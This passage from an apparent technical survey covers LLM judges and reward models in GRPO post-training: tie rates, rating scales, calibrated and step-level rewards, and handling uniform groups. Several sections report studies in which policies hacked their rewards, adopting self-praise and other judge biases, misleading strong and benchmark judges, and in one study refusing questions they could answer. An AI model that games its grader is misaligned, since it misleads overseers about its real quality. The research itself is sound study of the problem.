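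The researchers tested four features: particular words, a particular format, blessings, and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, for instruction following, and HealthBench, for medical questions. Each of the eight runs had a bias toward one feature, and reward hacking appeared in six of them. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the particular format on HealthBench. The researchers think the policy rarely produced those features there, and GRPO can reinforce a feature only if at least one answer in the response group has it.

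The researchers set the start of hacking at the first step where two measures had both passed a threshold: the gap between the total and clean scores, and how common the feature was among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result. The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly the feature was associated with success in the first 60 steps, where 1 means no association. The last column gives the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task (IFBench for VerInstruct, HealthBench for the medical queries).

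| Queries and bias | Odds ratio | Start of hacking | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

Training without an added bias raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3 on IFBench and from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. All six runs with an added bias ended with lower scores than the runs without one, and four ended below the untrained model. Self-praise took the longest to appear and lowered scores the most on both collections.

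According to the odds ratios, the features the policy adopted fastest already tended to appear alongside successful answers. Training may have reinforced both together, which corresponds to the covariance term in the variance formula. A policy can therefore pick up a bias on queries where quality varies a lot, not only where it varies little, and then apply it everywhere. With only six runs, the pattern is suggestive, though the policy adopted the features in the same order when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

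Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that policies learn biases and lose real ability as a result. It does not separate easy queries from hard ones, so it does not show that policies learn these biases faster where the clean scores are nearly equal.

### Errors that judges make on their own

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges without added bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they identified the rubric criteria the judge had newly marked as satisfied. They counted a mark as wrong if three frontier models from different companies all rejected it.

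With the weak judge, the share of new marks that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, an external test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

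The decomposition would predict this rise if the policy makes the easy real improvements first and the judge's errors account for a growing share of the remaining gains. But the share could also rise because the policy gets better at causing errors, and the measurement does not separate the two explanations.

Many of the wrong marks involved fine distinctions. The judges gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), treated implied points as stated (35%), or accepted something merely related to the requirement (29%). The mix of these errors was similar for both judges, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often.

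Training with a more accurate judge still left the policy biased. Judges with the rubric preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate, a bias that came from what the rubric left out.

#### The policy's own success rate

How much a policy can exploit its grader depends on how often the policy is wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models judge their own answers to GSM8K problems and trained them to prefer the answers they had accepted. Zhou made the problems hard for the models by having them answer with little reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of accepted answers rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%, so at least 78% of the accepted answers were wrong by the end.

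If *E* is the policy's accuracy, the gap between the share of answers accepted and the share that is correct is

$$(1-E)\,\rho^+-E\,\rho^-\le 1-E$$

When the models could reason normally, they solved 76% to 88% of problems before training, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The gap depends more on the policy's success rate than on the benchmark's difficulty label. On difficult MATH problems, of which the 4-billion-parameter model solved 64%, the gap before training was about 9 points. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap barely changed.

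In Wang's experiments, the result varied with the judge. The table covers the 0.5-billion-parameter policy before training and after 150 steps. The second column gives the probability, before training, that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Correct answer scored higher | Answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
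| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.4% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 82.9% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.2% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 75.9% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.0% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

The smaller policy's accuracy did not change when it was trained with the best judge, and fell below 10% with the two weakest. The judge may not be the reason for the lack of improvement, because training this policy on an answer key did not detectably improve it either. The larger policy gained 5.4 points from training on an answer key, while none of the judges raised its average accuracy by more than 3.7 points.

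The two weakest judges in the table ended up accepting essentially every answer. This saturation was a result of training, and possibly also a cause of poor training. A judge may tell an early policy's answers apart reasonably well, then give full marks to everything once the policy has learned what the judge accepts.

### Small judges trained on a stronger judge's labels

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a judge's labels affect a grader trained on them and, through that grader, the policy. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on these scores to serve as smaller judges.

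Some of the smaller judges learned to give a score immediately, which effectively makes them reward models. Others learned to copy the strong judge's written reasoning before giving a score. Each smaller judge's probability-weighted average score then served as the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. The strong judge evaluated the policies on 1,000 new queries.

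Policies exploited every judge that did not reason before scoring. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the strong judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

Policies trained with the reasoning judges got much better scores from the strong judge, and these scores kept improving, with a rapid rise after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read one policy's answers, they found that it had earned its high scores by misleading the strong judge rather than by serving users better. The same answers also misled a different judge on a public benchmark.

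Agreement with the strong judge on ordinary answers did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Rubrics raised the first judge's agreement to 89.7, higher than any of the reasoning judges, but policies still exploited it. The answers used to measure agreement were generated before the policies learned to exploit their judges.

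When the researchers trained reasoning judges on the strong judge's scores alone, without its reasoning, policies exploited them in the same way they exploited judges that did not reason. Policies trained against judges that had copied shorter reasoning were also weaker.

The strong judge both supplied the labels and evaluated the policies, so the experiment is a good test of whether a smaller judge can substitute for a larger one, but not of whether the policies improved, which would require an independent measure of quality.

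### What a policy inherits from its judge

Yue and Vance used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as policies. Most of the judges were open models of similar size that estimated the probability that an answer was correct. The policy received a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for saying "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

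At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong. Policies trained with the judge learned to answer every question. Llama trained with the judge gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when trained on an answer key.

A stricter threshold, the obvious remedy, can reject correct answers. To accept only 35% of answers, the judge had to reject everything with a probability of 0.98 or less. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so Rome earned no reward. Because the judge's scores were bunched near the top, tiny differences between them determined whether an answer earned full reward or none.

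That difference depended more on the kind of question than on whether the answer was right. The judges were less sure about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, than about those of present-day countries. The table shows results after training on PopQA, a collection of factual questions. "Capitals refused" is the share of former-state capitals that each policy knew before training and declined to give afterwards. The score is out of 100, with half credit for "I don't know".

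| Grader | Llama's score on new questions | Capitals refused, Llama | Capitals refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% | 0% |
| Judge, usual threshold | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Judge, accepts 50% | 74.3 | 88% | 15% |
| Judge, accepts 35% | 69.0 | 98% | 82% |

A judge's doubt about a whole kind of question creates reward differences between queries, which would normally cancel out of the advantages. But "I don't know" always earns 0.5, so the doubt also changes how the reward for an attempted answer compares with the reward for "I don't know" on the same question. Any fixed reward for one type of response could have the same effect.

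A few rejected answers were enough to make Llama refuse most questions about unseen former-state capitals. The 750 training questions included 12 about such capitals that Llama answered correctly, and the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. To test whether these rejections caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied the judge's rejections at a milder threshold, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only the 12 verdicts. Llama refused 5% of questions about the unseen capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

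The policies also turned differences in the judges' rejection rates into nearly all-or-nothing refusals. The strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained on it refused 89% of the questions in the first group and only 5% of those in the second. Training had not erased the capitals, because when the researchers prevented policies trained with strict judges from saying "I don't know", the policies gave the correct capital for at least 90% of the questions they had refused.

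A grader's mistakes about individual answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. A judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones. Correct knowledge carried over little better, and even the best-informed graders improved only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. The form of answers did carry over, and in all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the policy also gave longer answers to new questions.

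Yue and Vance also trained policies without a judge or an answer key. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and treated an answer as correct if at least 20 of the samples agreed on it. These policies scored on average within 0.2 points of those trained on the answer key, and refused about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals. However, the best agreement threshold differed between datasets, and choosing it requires some labelled questions.

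The former-state capitals were hard for the judges but not for the policies. The results also come from short factual answers with an option to abstain, so they may not apply to essays or reports. They suggest that errors on hard queries matter most when the queries share a recognisable feature, because the policy can then apply what it learned to every query with that feature.

### Few results separated by difficulty

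None of these studies trains a reward model on a judge's labels and separately reports real policy gains on hard queries. Liu and colleagues come closest, since the public benchmark they used has a section of hard prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs scored 86.2% on that section, nearly matching OpenAI's o3. But that policy too had learned to mislead the benchmark's judge, so the score is not evidence of better answers.

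Results for agents that take many steps are also rare. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found no studies that trained agents with faulty graders. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, have since trained computer-use agents on rewards from a distilled judge. The judge, a model with 9 billion parameters, learned from larger models' labels of agents' attempts at 10,905 tasks. It gave continuous scores based on seven aspects of each attempt and the quality of its individual steps.

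The researchers used this judge to train two agents in three settings and compared it with the hand-written rules normally used for those tasks. On new tasks, the agents trained with the judge succeeded 29.8% of the time on average, compared with 26.5% for those trained with the rules. Success was also measured with the rules, so the gain is unlikely to have come from fooling the judge.

Wan and colleagues report results by setting rather than by difficulty, and each setting mixes easy and hard tasks. The agents succeeded least often on tasks in the Chrome browser, where the judge's advantage over the rules was 3.5 points for one agent and 6.1 for the other. In the operating-system tasks, one agent gained 3.3 points with the judge and the other lost 2.5. In the presentation program Impress, the gains were about 8 points and 1 point. These figures show no clear relation between difficulty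 and the benefit of the judge.

Judges of such agents were much less accurate on the hard runs in OSReward, so breaking down the results by difficulty is especially important here. But each setting had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, too few to divide into easy and hard groups with any confidence.

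## Getting finer distinctions from the judge and the reward model

Developers can try to strengthen a weak signal by changing how the judge scores answers or how the reward model learns from the scores. Some changes, such as a longer rating scale, need almost no extra resources, while others need a much larger judge or a set of correct labels. All of these changes make rewards differ more, which helps only if the answers differ in quality.

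### A finer scale

The change that needs the least extra compute is to let the judge give partial marks. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compares having the judge mark each rubric criterion true or false with having it rate how well the answer meets each criterion from 0 to 10. The reward is the weighted sum of these marks, so with five equally weighted criteria, an answer can earn 6 different rewards under true-or-false marking and 51 under ratings. Both methods need the same number of judge calls.

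The researchers trained two small policies with each of two judges in each of two subjects. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the share of uniform groups in seven. A stronger model graded each policy on two tests, and ratings gave the higher mean score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That count could easily be due to chance, but the result depended on the judge. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of 0.011 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, they did better in only three of eight.

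Ratings did not make the judges consistently more accurate. Measured against the consensus of three stronger models, accuracy rose in three of four settings for Qwen2.5-3B and fell in all four for GPT-OSS-20B, even though GPT-OSS-20B was the judge whose ratings trained better policies. The accuracy of ratings is not quite comparable with that of true-or-false marks, because a mark is either right or wrong, while a rating can get partial credit. For example, a rating of 7 counts as 90% accurate if the consensus is 8. Both measures also pool criteria from all queries, so they don't show how well a judge ranks the answers to a single query.

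Ratings were more repeatable in seven of the eight settings, which may explain part of the benefit. If a judge's repeated marks agree 90% of the time, the noise on one criterion has a standard deviation of 0.22 under true-or-false marking, because each disagreement is the full difference between 0 and 1. With the same agreement score, a rating judge's repeated marks may differ by only a point or so, and if its errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 0.09.

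#### StepFun's choice of a coarser scale

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes the opposite decision. StepFun dropped the "partially satisfied" verdict, on which judges agreed less. A partly met requirement therefore earns nothing, and an undesirable feature that is only partly present gets the full penalty. StepFun wanted to keep the policy from earning reward for half-finished work, and expected a clearer signal to speed up training.

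Merging the categories does not always reduce noise. Suppose two judges split between "not" and "partially satisfied" on a share *d<sub>N</sub>* of criteria, and between "partially" and "fully satisfied" on a share *d<sub>F</sub>*. For a desirable feature, these splits contribute the following to the average squared difference between the judges' marks:

$$\text{three values: }\tfrac14(d_N+d_F),\qquad\text{two values: }d_F$$

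The merged scale removes the first kind of disagreement but doubles the size of the second, from half a mark to a full mark. The merged scale is less noisy only if *d<sub>F</sub>* is less than a third of *d<sub>N</sub>*.

The two findings are compatible because StepFun looked at agreement between judges, while the ratings experiment measured ties and trained policies. StepFun also got fine distinctions by splitting each task into many narrow criteria. A report graded on 20 equally weighted criteria can still earn 21 different totals. This works less well on queries the policy mostly fails, because if a report fully meets almost none of the criteria, partial credit may be the only thing that separates it from a worse one.

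### Averaging over the judge's score probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every score it might give, and reporting only one score discards most of that information. Developers can instead use the average

$$\bar s=\sum_k k\,p_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of score *k*. Suppose a judge considers 8 the likeliest score for two answers, with a probability of 60% each time. For one answer, it gives 9 a probability of 30% and 7 a probability of 10%. For the other, it reverses those two. The likeliest scores tie at 8, but the averages are 8.2 and 7.8.

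Averaging several sampled ratings from the judge estimates the same quantity less efficiently. With ten sampled ratings per answer, the gap of 0.4 in this example would have a standard error of 0.27, so the order would sometimes come out wrong. Reading the probabilities gives the exact averages in one pass through the model, but some commercial services do not provide them. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning may also largely determine the score, leaving little probability on the others.

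Lee and colleagues scored answers this way, but the most direct test of a probability as a reward comes from mathematics. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a variant of GRPO on 5,584 competition-style problems, changing only the reward between runs. In one run, the reward was the probability that the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, gave to "correct" rather than "incorrect" without seeing the reference answers. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 75.5% in that run. It reached 72.8% with random rewards and 76.9% with rewards based on an answer key.

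The judge's probabilities also helped distinguish correct answers when they were rare. In groups of eight with one correct answer, the judge gave that answer the highest reward 52.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. However, no run used plain yes-or-no verdicts from the same judge, so the experiment does not show how much the probabilities added over such verdicts.

Small differences in probability can also come from the wording of the question, including the order of the options. When Agnihotri and Kapoor listed the two options in only one order, the judge's accuracy was 5.4 percentage points lower on one benchmark and 8.8 points lower on RM-Bench. They therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, which doubles the number of passes.

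### Comparing the answers to one query

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still prefer one when comparing them directly. Landesberg found this with GPT-5, which gave both answers in most pairs the same score when scoring them separately but rarely declared a tie when comparing them.

Lyngkhoi and colleagues present a library with a mode that puts all the answers to a query into one prompt and requires the judge to give a strict ranking. They describe this mode as a "better signal for GRPO" and list it among their defences against reward hacking. It needs only one judge call per group, but the prompt grows with the number and length of the answers. The judge must also read them all at once, which may be difficult for long research reports.

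A strict ranking guarantees differences even where none are real. If the ranks serve as rewards for a group of eight, GRPO always gives the answers these advantages, from first place to last:

$$+1.53,\ +1.09,\ +0.65,\ +0.22,\ -0.22,\ -0.65,\ -1.09,\ -1.53$$

When answers are ranked, the absolute values of their advantages add up to 7.0 for every query. With pass-or-fail rewards, the sum averages 0.81 when the policy succeeds 2% of the time. Ranking therefore gives hard queries much more influence, whether or not the judge can tell the answers apart.

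Suppose one of the eight answers is correct and the other seven are equally wrong. A perfect pass-or-fail grader would give the correct answer an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. A strict ranking that puts the correct answer first gives it only +1.53, and gives positive advantages to the three wrong answers ranked second, third and fourth. If the judge ordered the wrong answers at random, these errors would partly cancel over many updates. If the judge preferred longer ones, the policy would learn to write longer wrong answers.

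Averaging several rankings, with the answers shuffled each time, reduces the effect of their order. But if the judge can't tell the answers apart, their average ranks move closer together, and GRPO magnifies the remaining gaps when it divides by the standard deviation. To prevent this, developers would have to drop the division or treat small gaps as ties.

#### Pairwise comparisons

Comparing answers in pairs makes it easier to keep real ties. The judge compares each pair in both orders, so a bias towards the first answer produces a tie. Each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

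The drawback is the number of calls. A group of eight answers has 28 pairs, so judging every pair in both orders takes 56 calls, while scoring each answer separately takes eight. A knockout tournament needs only seven comparisons, or 14 in both orders. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe a similar tournament used to train Kimi K3, a large open model, in which the judge first writes a rubric and then compares candidates. However, a knockout mainly identifies the winner. The four answers that lose in the first round remain tied, and a good answer can be among them if it was paired with the best one.

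Better comparisons can also teach a policy to win comparisons without writing better answers. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama policy with a pairwise reasoning judge. The policy did very well on hard prompts, but partly by misleading the benchmark's judge.

### Reference answers, tools and time to reason

The methods described so far make better use of the information the judge already has. If the judge cannot tell which answer is right, it needs more information or more time. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, judges ranked competition-mathematics solutions more accurately when they were given a correct one. A reference solution adds little to the cost of each call, but someone has to produce and check it. For open-ended tasks, the closest substitute is a detailed rubric.

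Tools matter most when the evidence lies outside the text. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested their own judge, based on Qwen3.8-27B. When it was more than 90% confident that an answer was correct, it was right 87% to 94% of the time on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but only 74% of the time on programming problems. They attribute the gap to the judge reading code without running it, which leaves it unable to tell which hidden test will fail. Adjusting its confidence with 100 labelled programming answers made the probabilities more realistic. However, when the judge was confident in two programs and one was faulty, running both could show which one it was, and the adjustment could not.

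#### Reasoning before the verdict

*ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing the better of two answers. It is built on QwQ-32B, a model already trained to reason. It scored 86.3% on RM-Bench, while the best of five conventional reward models scored 70.9%. On RewardBench, an older collection of answer pairs with less subtle differences, that conventional model did better, with 95.1% against 92.3%. The models also differed in size and training data, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap on RM-Bench.

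Reasoning before each judgment takes a lot of compute during policy training. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 57,344 tokens per judgment, and Agnihotri and Kapoor estimate that a judge writing 8 to 32 critiques per answer would have to generate 10 to 100 times as much text as one whose probability is read directly.

Asking a small judge to write a critique before its verdict can make its rewards less useful. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compares judges that write a critique before a true-or-false verdict with judges that give the verdict first. Judges that gave the verdict and then a critique had the highest mean score, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, this order beat the critique-first version in all eight. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. A critique written after the verdict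 cannot change that verdict, so any advantage over giving no critique must come from the different instructions or from chance.

A short critique from a 3-billion-parameter model is very different from the reasoning of a model trained to reason at length. The two results suggest that time to reason helps only judges that can use it.

### Training on hard cases and asking a stronger judge

Developers can also focus training on the pairs the reward model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues did this in the last of three training stages. Their partly trained model judged each pair several times, and they kept the pairs it misjudged at least once. They then trained the model with GRPO on those pairs alone, rewarding correct verdicts.

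| Training stage | RewardBench overall | Chat Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B before training | 90.43% | 80.48% |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | 91.98% | 86.51% |
| Imitation of selected reasoning | 92.11% | 86.18% |
| Further training on hard cases | 92.30% | 83.55% |

The last stage raised the overall result by only 0.19 points, through gains on ordinary conversations and reasoning problems. It lowered accuracy on Chat Hard, the subset of deliberately tricky conversations, by 2.63 points. The training pairs that are hard for a model may therefore differ from the pairs that benchmark designers consider hard.

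Chen and colleagues trained three smaller models to imitate reasoning that had reached the correct verdict. Accuracy on Chat Hard rose by 13 to 22 points even when they chose the reasoning at random. Choosing the most confident reasoning instead added at most another 1.5 points.

Both kinds of training used a collection of about 80,000 pairs with known preferences. If a reward model's only labels come from a judge that ties or guesses on hard queries, it has no correct verdicts to learn from on those queries. Giving the hard pairs more weight would train the reward model to reproduce the judge's ties and mistakes more exactly. Developers would first have to relabel these pairs with an answer key, a better judge or human experts. TraceLift avoided this problem by inserting known flaws into sound reasoning.

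The reward model's own training can also lack a signal. If every sampled verdict on a pair is wrong, all of them receive the same reward and the pair causes no update. A reward based only on the verdict also scores a careful critique the same as a confused one that reaches the same conclusion. To address this, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, had specialist teacher models assess each word of a student reward model's critiques. The student learned to favour words to which the teacher assigned a higher probability than the student did. This raised average benchmark results by about 5% relative to ordinary reinforcement learning on mixed data.

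Specialising a reward model can also make it less accurate in other areas. Before they combined the specialists, Su and colleagues found that training a small reward model on mathematics raised its accuracy on mathematics from 86.6% to 96.4% but lowered its accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%. Developers who train on one kind of hard case therefore need to check the model's accuracy on other kinds.

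#### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A stronger judge may be affordable if it grades only the cases the reward model is unsure about, as Xu and colleagues propose. *PAIR* estimates that a typical run takes 0.77 million reward computations. If the reward model sent the judge a tenth of them, the judge would grade about 77,000.

Whether this helps depends on how developers detect uncertainty. When a reward model trained on comparisons gives two answers nearly the same score, it is predicting that the judge would be about equally likely to prefer either one, so a small gap can serve as a warning. This test would also send the judge many pairs that really are equal in quality, wasting those calls. A reward model trained to predict scores gives no such warning. If it predicts 0.99 for every answer, it could have assessed the answers correctly or only learned that the judge is lenient.

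Both checks would miss confident mistakes. The leading reward model that scored slightly below chance on the hard part of RM-Bench may have made many of them. The stronger judge also has to be better on the cases it receives, and developers can check this only on cases with known answers.

### Calibrated and step-level rewards

A calibrated reward is a probability that matches how often answers are correct, so about 80% of answers with a reward of 0.8 should be right. Agnihotri and Kapoor built such a reward from FxAI-DM, a judge that chooses between named options without writing any text. They had also tested this judge on code. Both work for FuturixAI, which made the model, so independent tests would be valuable.

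They adjusted the judge's probability *p* with two fitted numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$r=\sigma\big(a\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}+b\big)$$

The formula was fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and stayed fixed while the policy trained. It preserves the order of the answers, so it cannot break a tie or correct a wrong preference. It does change the size of the differences between their scores, which affects the update because this version of GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

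A calibrated judge can still fail to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If 17% of a policy's answers are correct, a judge that scores every answer 0.17 is perfectly calibrated, but the policy learns nothing from those scores.

On the full set of 5,584 problems, the calibrated reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% reached with the answer key. This was 1.3 points higher than with the ordinary 27-billion-parameter judge, a difference within the noise of the test.

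#### Credit for partly correct solutions

For hard problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor added a reward for progress. They divided each solution into *n* steps and asked the judge which step contained the first error. If *q<sub>k</sub>* is the judge's probability for step *k*, and *q*<sub>0</sub> its probability that there is no error, then

$$\text{progress}=q_0+\sum_{k=1}^{n}q_k\,\frac{k-1}{n}$$

A ten-step solution with a certain first error in step 9 has a progress score of 0.8, and one that goes wrong in step 2 has a score of 0.1. The reward without an answer key was

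$$r_{\text{step}}=r+\tfrac12(1-r)\cdot\text{progress}$$

They also tried combining the progress score with the answer key, so that a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned half its progress score. The two wrong solutions in the example would earn 0.40 and 0.05, whereas the key alone would give both zero.

The experiment used 1,758 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had solved at most three times in eight attempts, including 823 that it had failed all eight times. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and on its hardest level after 50 training steps.

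| Reward | MATH-500 | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 44.8% |
| Calibrated judge with progress, no answer key | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Answer key | 75.3% | 50.6% |
| Answer key with progress | 75.7% | 52.1% |

The reward without a key improved the policy, but less than the key did. Combining the key with progress gave the highest accuracy. Each result comes from a single run, and the gaps between the three trained policies are too small to rule out chance. Testing one saved model twice gave results almost a point apart. On the training problems, the combined reward did slightly worse than the key alone, at 21.6% against 23.0%.

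The judge was overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were. Correct answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap about a third as large as the answer key's. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. That should correct the average probability but may not widen the gap, because lowering every probability also lowers the rewards for correct answers.

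Progress did give the policy something to learn from when every attempt failed, which happened in 42% to 51% of groups in the combined run. The method needs solutions with steps that can be right or wrong, so it may not carry over to essays. Each training step also took about 8 minutes, compared with 4 for the key alone. The version without a key took 13.5 minutes because the judge had to answer both questions about every solution.

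#### Rewards for individual words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, divided a judge's reward among the tokens of the answer. They calculated how much each token had contributed to the judge's verdict on a criterion, turned these contributions into shares *α<sub>t</sub>* that add up to 1, and gave token *t* the reward

$$r_t=\alpha_t\,r$$

This takes one backward pass through the judge, which requires access to its parameters. The judge was a frozen copy of the untrained policy. On ResearchQA, a collection of academic questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9 with this method and 65.9 when every token received the whole answer's reward.

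The method assigns credit within an answer but does not help the judge compare answers. If every answer fails every criterion, all the token rewards are zero. If every answer gets the same positive reward, the policy is still updated. Zhang and colleagues base each token's advantage on the reward still to come, which is greatest at the start of an answer and shrinks towards the end. Early tokens therefore tend to get positive advantages and late ones negative, even though the judge has found no answer better than another.

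### Testing whether the new differences track quality

Each of these remedies can lower the tie rate without improving the signal. Suppose a change separates a share *t* of all pairs that the judge used to tie, and orders a share *c* of those pairs correctly. If the other pairs stay as they were, the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of wrongly ordered ones rises by

$$t(2c-1)$$

If *c* is 0.5, the change adds only noise, no matter how many ties it breaks, and if *c* is below 0.5, the change makes the signal worse.

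The experiment with critiques shows that counting ties is not enough to predict which verdicts will train a better policy. In all four settings, Qwen2.5-3B judged 1 to 8 percentage points more pairs to be ties when it gave its verdict before the critique, yet the policies trained on those verdicts did better in all eight comparisons.

To measure *c*, developers can take pairs that the old method tied and compare the new order with an independent one, such as a verified solution or a blind ranking by experts. About 100 pairs are enough to distinguish a *c* of 0.6 from guessing at two standard errors, and about 400 are enough for a *c* of 0.55. The pairs should come from different queries, because pairs from the same group share answers and so are not independent. Hard queries need their own test, since a change that helps on easy queries could raise the overall *c* even if *c* is only 0.5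 on hard ones.

A quicker check is to have the judge choose the best of several answers. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, two judges were given the full rubric and scored answers from 0 to 100. Their picks beat a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points when choosing from 4 answers and 17.2 points when choosing from 40. However, the final grader was another language model using the same rubric, so it might have shared some of the judges' mistakes.

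For problems with checkable answers, developers can use the policy to help check whether the judge is finding real errors. Agnihotri and Kapoor took 800 failed solutions and had the untrained policy finish each one from just before the step that the judge had flagged as the first error, then from just after it. The policy reached the correct answer 13.3% of the time without the flagged step and 6.9% of the time with it. With a randomly chosen step, the figures were 9.1% and 9.7%, so the judge was finding steps that made a correct answer less likely. The progress reward also assumes that a solution with a later first error is better than one with an earlier first error, which this test does not show. Developers could test that assumption by comparing how often the policy reaches the correct answer when it continues from the sound parts of different solutions to the same problem.

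## Changing the training when the grader cannot tell answers apart

Developers who can't get a better grader can still change which queries the policy trains on, which answers go into a response group, or how rewards become advantages. Some of these changes help the policy solve hard queries, while others only save computation. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems with exact answer checkers, so they mainly cover queries that are hard for the policy, not for the grader.

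### Dropping uniform groups

Without a KL penalty, dropping uniform groups only changes how many groups the update averages over. Developers can also resample by generating more groups until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. *EP-GRPO* (2026) gives DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as an example.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with three runs each. It also tested its own method, which adds made-up "virtual" rewards to uniform groups.

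| Treatment of uniform groups | Accuracy on MATH | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them (GRPO) | 65.0% | 1.0× |
| Drop them | 67.1% | 1.0× |
| Drop them and resample | 68.3% | 1.8× |
| Add virtual rewards | 74.1% | 1.0× |

Dropping and resampling gave small gains relative to the variation between runs, which was about 1.5 points. The GRPO baseline may also have been weak. The model solved 86.3% of GSM8K's easier problems before training, but only 65.3% after GRPO and 69.7% with virtual rewards.

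Resampling rarely rescues a hard query. If the policy succeeds with a small probability *p*, the chance of at least one success among *G* answers is

$$1-(1-p)^G\approx Gp$$

as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out. At a success rate of 0.5%, the policy needs about 200 answers to find one success. In practice, resampling fills the batch with easier queries, and the hard ones drop out of training.

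Uniform groups tend to occur alongside poor results. Across 245 training configurations, He and colleagues found a correlation of −0.79 between the uniform-group rate in the first 100 steps and final accuracy. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of queries on which every answer failed and the policy's performance. But weak policies and hard problems produce both uniform groups and low accuracy, so these correlations don't show how much removing uniform groups would help.

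### Choosing queries by difficulty

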